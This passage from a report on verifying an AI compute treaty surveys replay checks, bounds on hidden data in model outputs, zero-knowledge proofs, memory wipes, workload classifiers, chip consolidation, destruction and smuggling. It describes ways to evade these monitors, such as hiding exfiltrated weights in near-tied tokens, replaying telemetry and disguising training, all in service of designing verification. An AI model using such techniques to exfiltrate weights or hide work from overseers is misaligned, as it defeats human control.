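Exact replay could expose extra requests that an owner secretly added to a declared batch, since batch size affects rounding. When Cankaya compared results from an A100 with an ordinary rerun on an H100, the normal differences between the chips hid the effect. Even exact replay would show only the number of requests, not their contents. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size often left no trace. An owner could also use software designed to give the same result at any batch size, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does with its V4 model. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software whose rounding reveals the batch size.

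Cankaya did not test his method against an attacker, and it covers only inference. Training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order more often than inference software does, though developers can avoid this. Until they do, auditors who retrain segments of a training transcript will have to allow some error.

### Measuring what replay cannot explain

Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences and test whether they are larger than an honest machine would produce. Chatbots normally choose tokens partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the verifier knows the seed, it can add the same random numbers to its own scores for the possible tokens. It then calculates:

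divergence = score of the verifier's preferred token − score of the token the owner reported

The divergence is zero when the two tokens match, and more than 98% of them did. If they differ, the value is small when the two were nearly tied and large when the declared model was very unlikely to have chosen the token being checked. The verifier averages the values over many tokens. It can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to five times as efficient as generating the answer token by token.

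The researchers tested whether this method would reveal common errors and shortcuts, including using the wrong seed and storing the weights in four bits to save money. With 300 tokens, the test ranked a four-bit model as more suspicious than an unaltered one over 99.9% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect all the main deviations. A small change in how randomly the model chose its words was harder to detect in Qwen3-30B, because results from A100s and H200s differed even when both ran the model correctly.

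An average over many tokens is good for finding a cheaper model, but a careful owner might hide data in just a few of them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, therefore calculated how much data could leave in answers that pass. If the verifier would accept only one token at some point, that token can carry no hidden information. If it would accept two, the choice can carry one bit, and in general:

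hidden bits ≤ log₂(number of acceptable tokens)

They generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts, using four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity remained available for hidden data. They estimate that an attacker who could otherwise smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is just under 0.1 bits. Cankaya and colleagues had already assumed about this rate, 0.1 bits per token, when they estimated a leak of 40 million bits per second from 200,000 chips, so the test would not reduce that leak.

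The researchers did not build a working attack. Their bound should be pessimistic for the prompts they used, but an attacker could search for prompts that produce more near-ties, and the researchers leave open how many exist. Their security model also assumes that the verification server and the logs are trustworthy. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and below 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, a unit of 256 H100s producing 385,000 tokens a second would trigger up to 3,850 false alarms a second at 1%, or up to 38 at 0.01%.

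The workshop paper *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* generalises this idea. The prover would have to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output. In information theory, the unexplained part is −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability that the permitted calculation gave to the actual token. A token given a 99% probability leaves 0.014 bits unexplained, while one given 0.1% leaves about 10 bits. The paper sketches a plan for a prototype.

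### Proving a result without showing the data

Zero-knowledge proofs, which could make the sealed room unnecessary, rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose an owner claims that a table of numbers C is the product of two other tables, A and B. Instead of multiplying A by B, the verifier can choose a random list of numbers r and check whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

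This takes far less arithmetic, and if even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. A zero-knowledge proof extends such random checks to the whole model and uses commitments to hide A, B and C from the verifier. *NanoZK* (2026) explains that some steps in a language model are harder to convert into this form because they are not simple multiplications or additions. The calculation must also be exactly repeatable, so rounding can still cause problems.

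In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens on one A100. The pass itself requires about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × 13 × 10⁹ × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP

An A100 can perform up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the pass takes 0.17 seconds at full speed or 0.43 seconds at 40% utilisation. The proof therefore takes roughly 1,900 to 4,700 times as long as the calculation. Committing to the weights takes another 986 seconds, but the owner can reuse that commitment.

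Baker and colleagues put the overhead at around 500,000-fold. A different baseline could explain much of the gap. When a model generates an answer one token at a time, the chip must read all the weights from memory for each token. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, this takes an A100 about 7 milliseconds. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a newer system, *ZKTorch* (2025), needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model of that size, or about 380,000 times as long. By the same measure, attributing zkLLM's 803 seconds to a single token would give about 60,000, but this would overstate zkLLM's overhead because its proof covers 2,048 tokens at once.

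The choice between these figures matters a lot for a treaty. In one of Cankaya's examples, auditors check 3,200 exchanges a day from a service that handles two trillion tokens. That sample is about one part in 100,000 of the service's computing. Proving it would add 5% to the service's computing at a 5,000-fold overhead, but at a 500,000-fold overhead it would take five times as much computing as running the service.

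Zero-knowledge proofs may be getting faster. *zkLLMPoT* reported a proof time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, about a sixth of zkLLM's time, but the two proofs may not have covered the same amount of work. For now, Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative alternative to the sealed room, in case they mature into the better choice.

### Looking for work that nobody declared

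Replay and proofs show that a declared calculation gives the reported result, but not how much computing the owner used to get it. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner could hide other jobs by overstating the computing used for declared work, for example by claiming to have run a job more often than it did. An owner could also design a model whose answers a program could predict using much less computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness, because a "hollow" model can pass them with little computing.

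Wiping a machine's memory would at least stop its owner from keeping a secret job's data there between periods. Amodo Design's test, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*, fills the memory with random-looking numbers. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations. If the machine had kept other data in those locations, it would have to recalculate the missing numbers or fetch them from elsewhere, and the deadline is too short for either.

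Sending enough random numbers to fill a whole rack would take two to three hours, so the machine generates them itself from a short seed:

number at a location = hash(location, numbers at several earlier locations)

This chain makes shortcuts slow. In Amodo's design, replacing a missing number in the main memory requires at least 65,536 hashes, while the server's processor can calculate only about 40,900 within the one-millisecond deadline. The margin is 1.6-fold, so a hidden chip that calculated these hashes twice as fast as the processor could defeat the test. The verifier could respond with a longer chain or a shorter deadline, since data-centre networks react within microseconds.

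Amodo ran the full procedure on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer, and wiped an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured the main steps on a server with H200 chips. Scaled up, the results suggest that the procedure would take 43 minutes on one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, or more than 24 hours if the tray's disks are included. The machine has to wipe everything at the same time, or the owner could move data from one part to another. Amodo expects less than a gigabyte to remain unwiped. It has not yet worked out how to wipe the network switches, and it has not published any attempt to cheat the test.

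### Telling training from inference

A treaty that restricts training but permits inference also needs a way to tell the two apart. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. The data came from 1,404 runs covering nine chip models. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, each check of a site with 100,000 chips doing only inference would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

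The researchers also spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier with 20 kinds of disguise, such as slowing the chip down or mixing training with inference. Each time, they tested the classifier on a disguise left out of its training data. Accuracy averaged 92.2%, but it fell below 90% for five disguises and to about 43% for the hardest. These results assume that the chip's owner cannot alter the readings. On current chips, an owner who controls the software could replay old readings from a permitted job.

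In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and measured changes in the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier sorted work into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

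They tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%, and tested each one with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught training at least 99% of the time for three of the disguises. For the fourth, in which the owner mixed inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's main weights unchanged, it caught training only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then added a check for the brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights, which raised detection to at least 98%. Because they designed the check with this disguise in mind, it may do worse against an owner who also hides the dip. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, so a verifier would need longer recordings for jobs that update their weights less often.

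In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Saleh K. tried a third approach, running test calculations on a chip and measuring whether other work slows them down. This approach does not rely on the chip's own counters, but Kimpson and colleagues object that the tests still run on hardware the owner controls.

### How much work a power meter can miss

Kimpson and colleagues asked how much undeclared computing an owner could hide from a perfect power meter. On an A100, multiplying 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending on the data. The verifier has to allow for the higher figure, so an owner can run the declared job on data that needs less energy and use the difference for secret work. Hidden operations on 8-bit numbers used as little as 0.51 picojoules each, and the chip can perform them twice as fast as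 16-bit ones.

Two things limit the hidden work: the spare energy and the time left on the chip. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, the upper bound is the smaller of:

h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

(1 − h) × 2

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when idle. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both expressions equal about 1.16. The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could have done at full speed in the declared format.

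Owners may be unable to hide this much in practice, because the bound combines the most favourable measurements from separate experiments, and the hidden operations that used the least energy only multiplied zeros. But the researchers constructed a schedule that hides at least 41% without changing the total energy. If the verifier can repeat the declared work under the conditions it observed, and the other restrictions they considered are in place, the bound drops to 5.9%. If that held for H100s, a site with 100,000 of them could still hide 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days. The experiments measured energy with the chip's own counter, so an outside meter still needs testing.

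### What nobody has tested

| Experiment | Largest test | Attempts to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay, Cankaya | A 4-billion-parameter model, in full only on an A100 | None |
| Statistical replay, Karvonen and colleagues | Models of up to 30 billion parameters on A100s and H200s | Simulated errors and shortcuts |
| Limiting hidden data, Rinberg and colleagues | Models of up to 30 billion parameters, 500 prompts | Calculated limit, no working attack |
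| Zero-knowledge proof, zkLLM | A 13-billion-parameter model on one A100 | Later work on "hollow" models |
| Memory wiping, samdorey | A Raspberry Pi, with the main steps timed on an H200 server | None |
| Built-in readings, Rahman and Tajdari | Up to eight chips at once | 20 kinds of disguise |
| Power probe, Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | Four kinds of disguise |
| Energy use, Kimpson and colleagues | One A100 at a time | A schedule built to hide work |

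No published experiment has combined these methods in a working data centre and let a determined opponent try to defeat them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even a demonstration version of their network gateway would take a small team of engineers a few months to build. In the disguise experiments, the researchers who built the classifiers also devised the attacks, and they changed only the software, whereas a state could also alter the chips, the firmware and the building.

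A chip owner could also combine weaknesses that researchers have so far studied separately. For example, the owner could secretly train a LoRA add-on while the chips handled ordinary requests. A 100-megabyte add-on would fit in the memory that a wipe leaves untouched. If the owner hid 0.1 bits in each token, a unit of 256 H100s could send the add-on out through its normal answers in about six hours.

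## Moving chips into monitored sites and verifying destruction

All these experiments try to establish what a working chip is doing. A chip without power cannot compute, so a verifier who can confirm that a chip is off does not need replay or proofs. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, states would gather their AI chips at declared sites, where inspectors would monitor them. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, those chips would have to stay off.

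The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would organise the inspections. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
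| New training runs | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Permitted runs above 10²² FLOP | Advance report with code and data, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared sites open to inspection |
| Deadline for declaring and gathering these groups | 120 days, with an updated register at least every 90 days |
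| Moving chips | 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval |
| Chips whose use inspectors cannot verify | Power off, with continual checks that it stays off |

The draft sets a lower limit for older models because 50 to 100 of them had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many, so a treaty cannot stop people from using them, but it can stop large modifications. The draft also counts every low-precision operation in full, which closes the loophole over number formats described earlier.

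The 16-chip limit applies to memory as well as speed. A group of chips exceeds it if the group can perform more than 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s exceed the limit. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if they exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job at any speed.

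Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips because a group that small computes slowly. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, it can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but needs two years for 10²⁴. Eight such groups could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months if the slow connections between them did not reduce efficiency. Linking the groups would break the treaty, but inspectors would have to find them to detect the violation.

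### How many sites the rule would reach

Nobody has a census of small clusters. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters greatly outnumber large ones, and fit it to data on AI supercomputers. A rough estimate can use the same kind of curve:

clusters between sizes x and y = K × (x⁻ᵃ − y⁻ᵃ)

The exponent a controls how quickly clusters become more common as they get smaller. K is set so that the chips add up to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The table covers two values of a and assumes that all of these chips are in clusters of between 16 and one million H100-equivalents. The deadlines come from an appendix to the draft, which proposes registering the largest clusters first.

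| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline in the appendix | Clusters, a = 0.7 | H100-equivalents, a = 0.7 | Clusters, a = 1 | H100-equivalents, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 210 | 15.5 million | 180 | 8.3 million |
| 1,000–10,000 | Day 10 | 900 | 2.6 million | 1,600 | 4.2 million |
| 100–1,000 | Day 100 | 4,500 | 1.3 million | 16,300 | 4.2 million |
| 16–100 | Year 2 | 14,600 | 0.6 million | 95,100 | 3.3 million |
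| Total | | about 20,000 | 20 million | about 113,000 | 20 million |

In either version, about 200 sites hold between 42% and 78% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI has matched about 44% of capacity to 86 sites. The 86 largest sites would hold 66% in the first version and 35% in the second, so the truth may lie between them. The number of small clusters is much less certain, because data on large machines are little help in estimating how many clusters have 20 or 50 chips. The real total could easily fall outside the range, and it will grow, because sales in 2026 alone should more than double the stock of chips.

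The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, which contradicts the 120 days in the treaty text. The longer period is more realistic. Scher and colleagues want to move clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger facilities, which by this estimate means between 19,000 and 111,000 moves. Doing this between day 10 and day 120 would require 170 to 1,000 moves a day.

### Why gathering chips helps

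A site needs cameras, a guarded gate and regular visits whether it holds 200 chips or 200,000. American nuclear power plants each have two resident government inspectors. Placing two at every cluster in the table would take between 40,000 and 226,000 people. If the clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips were moved into the larger sites, 2,200 to 3,600 inspectors would be enough. That would still be a big organisation compared with the IAEA, which monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities.

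The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state spread its chips over too many sites, the technical body could order it to move them into fewer. States would also try to keep AI chips separate from other computers to make inspectors' measurements easier to interpret.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. They regard complete shutdown as the last resort that makes an agreement enforceable at monitored sites, even if all other checks leave doubts.

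An idle site is easier to check with power meters than a working one. Kimpson and colleagues found that even a perfect meter on a working chip could miss a great deal of hidden computing. A site with 10,000 H100s draws 10 to 15 megawatts when it is running. With the racks off, its lights and cameras might need a few kilowatts. Switching on twenty chips would then add about 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary meter would show at once.

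### One cluster's move, step by step

Suppose a university owns 240 H100s in 30 servers.

For the inventory, the university reports the cluster to its government, which records the cluster and its network connections in the chip register. Inspectors visit to check the entry, look for tampering and run a short calculation on each chip. Under the draft, staff would go to the largest sites on the first day to stop anyone from carrying chips out before the count.

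The government gives two weeks' notice before moving chips, and the technical body approves the move. Under the draft, international inspectors accompany all major transfers, and the technical body can demand records of who had custody of the chips. Inspectors would need to seal the crates before departure, because someone could swap a server while the lorry is parked.

When the chips arrive, inspectors check their identity by examining the seals, comparing the serial numbers and repeating the calculation. If only 239 of the 240 chips work, the university's government still has to account for the remaining one.

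The university still owns its chips but uses them over the internet, much as it would use computing rented from a cloud company. The site operator declares each job, and inspectors can check the declaration using cameras, meters, network equipment and reruns of the job. At military and intelligence sites, the draft allows more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors.

If these checks are not good enough, inspectors would have to shut the chips down by disconnecting the grid supply, backup generators and batteries, then seal the switches and racks. They should test the chips before cutting the power, because a chip that is off cannot run a calculation or sign an attestation. A meter could show that a rack was drawing no power, but not whether someone had already replaced its chips with scrap.

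Shutdown is also easy to reverse, since a government could expel the inspectors and break the seals. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s would then pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Destruction takes longer to undo. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states got rid of both their chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed to develop superintelligence.

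Scher and colleagues don't propose destroying all chips. Doing so would give more warning time, but people would lose the use of existing AI. They think monitoring is feasible enough that the extra time is not clearly worth that loss. The draft treaty requires oversight when states destroy broken, surplus or retired chips. A state that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice, and in that time either hand over its larger clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable.

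### Proving that a chip is gone

Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission. Governments might buy broken chips at a reduced price so that repair shops do not get them first. The draft leaves the approved methods to an unwritten annex, so what follows sketches what it would need.

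An AI chip's valuable parts, the logic dies and the high-bandwidth memory, sit together in one package about the size of a biscuit. A technician can remove this package from a damaged circuit board and solder it to another, so crushing a server or drilling through its board could leave the package usable. Inspectors would have to watch the whole package go through a grinder, including the memory, which is scarce in China.

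A state that wanted to keep 1,000 chips might offer 1,000 dummies with the right serial numbers. For chips that still work, a speed test is a good defence. Multiplying two tables of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers takes:

2 × 16,384³ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹² operations

An H100 needs at least 9 milliseconds for the test calculation at full speed, and a chip a tenth as fast would need at least 89. The inspectors would choose the input numbers themselves and check the answer with the quick random test described in the section on zero-knowledge proofs. The room must have no outside connection, or a dummy could fetch the answers from a real chip elsewhere. The inspectors also have to keep each chip in sight from the time it is tested until it is ground up.

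Dead chips are harder to verify because the test requires a working chip. A state with its own chip factories could package dies that failed factory testing, present them as worn-out chips and keep its working ones. X-rays would not reveal the substitution, because a die that failed looks just like one that passed.

The remedy has to start at registration, when inspectors first test each chip. They could photograph the tiny scratches and irregularities on its package, then look for the same marks before destroying it. If the marks match, destroying the package means the state no longer has that chip, whether or not it had really failed. This would not help with chips that failed before inspectors registered them, so inspectors should be suspicious of a large initial stock of chips declared broken.

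Checking chips is easier in one respect than checking warheads, whose designs are secret. H100s are sold commercially, so inspectors could take genuine ones apart and compare suspicious chips with them as closely as they liked. Inspectors would not have genuine samples of chips that a state designed in secret for its military.

After a chip is destroyed, the inspectors would sign a certificate and close its entry in the register. Suppose a state reports 30,000 broken chips and the inspectors certify the destruction of 29,400. The other 600 stay on the register as working H100s, and the state has to present them to the inspectors. At the draft's assumed speed, those 600 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three weeks.

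Arms control offers encouraging precedents for supervised destruction, but they involve objects that are larger than chips and much harder to fake. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the ships that each power had to scrap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

### Objections and replies

Ordinary users might lose access to hardware they own. Scher and colleagues reply that individuals rarely own more than 16 H100s because they are expensive. Owners of small clusters could keep using them remotely, and governments could offer cheap electricity or buy the chips. Buying every cluster in the table smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents would cost between $58 billion and $234 billion at the draft's 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, though used chips should be cheaper.

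The definition may cover more people than intended. It includes graphics processors and sets the limit by memory. A good gaming card has 24 gigabytes, so fifty-four of them exceed the limit, and a large gaming café could become a declared AI site. The missing annex on what counts as an AI chip would have to exclude cases like this without letting states build clusters from gaming cards.

Single chips and groups of up to 16 would stay where they are. Under the draft, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales and notice new clusters, but would not have to register every chip. Scher and colleagues expect few chips to remain outside the larger clusters once those are registered. If 1% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were outside them, however, a violator could assemble 128 by collecting fewer than one in a thousand of those chips.

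A state could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious building, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. But the draft allows only 20 of these inspections a year in each country, and the Executive Council has to approve them unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Scher points out that no state has yet used it there.

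Gathering chips also creates targets, and rivals could use the register to find them. Scher and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, since a state that expects others to disable its data centres has less reason to break the treaty. As a last resort, their draft permits sabotage, seizure and military strikes to stop the development of superintelligence, and members would agree in advance not to retaliate. They do not require sites to be far from cities, because they think attackers could shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby. It is hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state accepting a strike on its territory without retaliating. A government that feared a strike would also have a reason to hide some chips as a reserve.

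The last objection is that if nearly all of a country's AI chips are in a few guarded places, its leaders can quickly take control of them. Scher and colleagues stress that the treaty does not transfer ownership to the state, and suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight. They also argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

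This reply addresses abuse of power at home, but it does not stop a government from seizing the sites and racing ahead of other states. At the draft's assumed speed, a million H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days, while a state is supposed to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that their draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or moving the most important sites to third countries that could confiscate the chips.

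## Checking where chips are: export controls as a trial

A treaty's chip register would have to show where every chip is, and the United States may soon require something similar for the AI chips it exports. It has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that these controls depend on the government knowing when a buyer passes a chip on, but give it no way to find out. Congress is close to passing a law to fill that gap. Export controls are the nearest thing to a trial of treaty verification, because they are the only setting in which governments are trying to make AI chips report information about themselves.

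### How many chips get through

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who co-authored a report on chip tracking from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had taken in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, potentially a third of China's computing capacity.

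The upper figure is more than five times the lower because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose investigators know of 50,000 smuggled chips. The total is 100,000 if they have found half, but 500,000 if they have found a tenth. Single cases account for very little. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 to 6,400 chips, little more than 1% of the 450,000.

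Feldgoise blames the long chain of sales, since a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Usually a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, the researcher Erich Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shipment can be a handful of chips or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. Smuggling sometimes shows in the paperwork. The American nonprofit C4ADS found high-value shipments with no recorded weight or freight cost and suspiciously round import values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

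Even the low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents is enough for 29 hidden sites of 10,000 each. No treaty with a threshold near 10²⁵ FLOP could work with losses this large. However, smugglers moved these chips when almost nobody was checking chips after their sale, so the figures are little help in predicting how many would escape a working system.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves, according to the text on the US Congress website. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a House version on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a statement by Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor.

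In June, Huizenga offered a softer text for the annual defence bill, in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It sets these deadlines:

| Time after the Act becomes law | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on possible mechanisms, their costs and a timetable |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| One year | Issue the final rules and start requiring a mechanism on exports |
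| Two years, then annually for three more years | Assess whether chips need stronger mechanisms |

By November, the Senate's defence bill also included the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the Act needed to enter the final defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported the next day that the Act had changed little, but Congress had not yet released or passed the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. If the president signs it in late December and the deadlines stay the same, exporters will have to comply by late December 2027.

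The June text requires a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands inside one. The mechanism does not have to be on the chip. Regular audits of the buyer's site would count, as would statements from a reliable American company that all its chips are accounted for. Another option is to send the chip a signal and time its reply. If a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or shows signs of tampering, the company may have to tell the government. Commerce may also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, much like a treaty register.

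The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a device that stops the chip outside a permitted area, or any physical change to the hardware. It does not forbid anyone from adding such features, although CAIS Action Fund's advocacy page, *The Chip Security Act*, describes the clause as an explicit ban on them. The text also exempts chips inside the United States, and it would not cover a chip that is already abroad unless someone moves or transfers it. It would therefore not cover most of the chips that smugglers have already taken to China.

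### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced "opt-in" software for managing data centres, and in May 2026 it made the resulting service, Fleet Intelligence, available for free, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported that on 30 November, as Congress was discussing the Act, Nvidia made the service compulsory for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

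The customer installs a small program on its servers that sends basic information about the servers and their chips to an online platform run by Nvidia. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the chips contain no GPS receiver or remote off switch for this purpose. The service also uses signal delays to check whether the chips are at an authorised site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results to answer audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

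Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia claimed to have sold by late 2025. Nvidia also plans to inspect some sites in person, but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to take part. In Southeast Asia, it may withhold official partner status from cloud companies that don't join its monitoring programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

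Other companies also see a market for location checks. GeoComply, which sells them, co-wrote *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper that urges Congress to pass the law and argues that existing technology can do the checks. Before such software existed, a company that wanted to be sure where its chips went might send employees to watch a production run and follow every sealed crate to its destination. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls that method expensive and prone to abuse. Treaty inspectors would have to do much the same if they escorted new chips from the factory.

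### How a fast reply limits distance

Delay-based checks work because no signal can travel faster than light. The verifier puts a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known location. The landmark sends a random number to the chip and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time, and the signature shows which chip answered.

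Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways:

maximum distance = reply time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose a company says that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. The reply takes 6 milliseconds to arrive, because the cable does not run in a straight line and the routers and the chip add some delay. If the signal travelled through fibre, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from Singapore. Sanya, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre. A smuggler might use a radio link instead, because radio waves travel through air about 1.5 times as fast as light travels through glass. That raises the strict limit to 900 kilometres, which still rules out China.

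A slow reply shows much less. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away through fibre. A circle of that radius includes both southern China and Kuala Lumpur, and a busy network or an indirect cable route could also slow the reply from a nearby chip. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. An owner can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it look closer. If a chip never replies quickly, the verifier has a reason to visit, but no proof of smuggling.

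The method is also less useful near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a landmark there after 2 milliseconds could be in Vietnam or China. Using several landmarks helps because the chip has to be where all their circles overlap. In a 2026 experiment, researchers used 169 public measurement points to place a server with Nvidia's B200 chips within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and rule out all 11 decoy sites. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often a verifier would achieve such precision.

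IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the idea by an American think tank, concludes that delay is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It recommends combining delay checks with a central chip register. Many existing chips may need only a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

### Recognising a chip without a stored key

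A delay check fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's key, because the chip can then go to China while an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur signs the replies. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by its distinctive physical traits instead of a stored key. In small tests, their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy.

The researchers who located the B200 server also tried fingerprinting chips. Their program measures how many clock cycles each part of a chip needs to read from each region of its memory. This pattern differs from one chip to the next, even within the same model. The typical reading varied by only 0.09 cycles on an RTX 5090 gaming chip that ran at full load for six hours. The method told apart all the Blackwell chips in the test.

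A method that makes no mistakes in a test of 30 chips could still have a true error rate of almost 10%. Even a 1% error rate would produce 10,000 wrong results each time the verifier checked a register of a million chips. A smuggler might also record a chip's pattern and program another machine to reproduce it. To prevent this, the verifier would have to request measurements that the smuggler could not predict, and set a deadline too short for the smuggler to get them from the real chip.

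### Benefits, costs and limits

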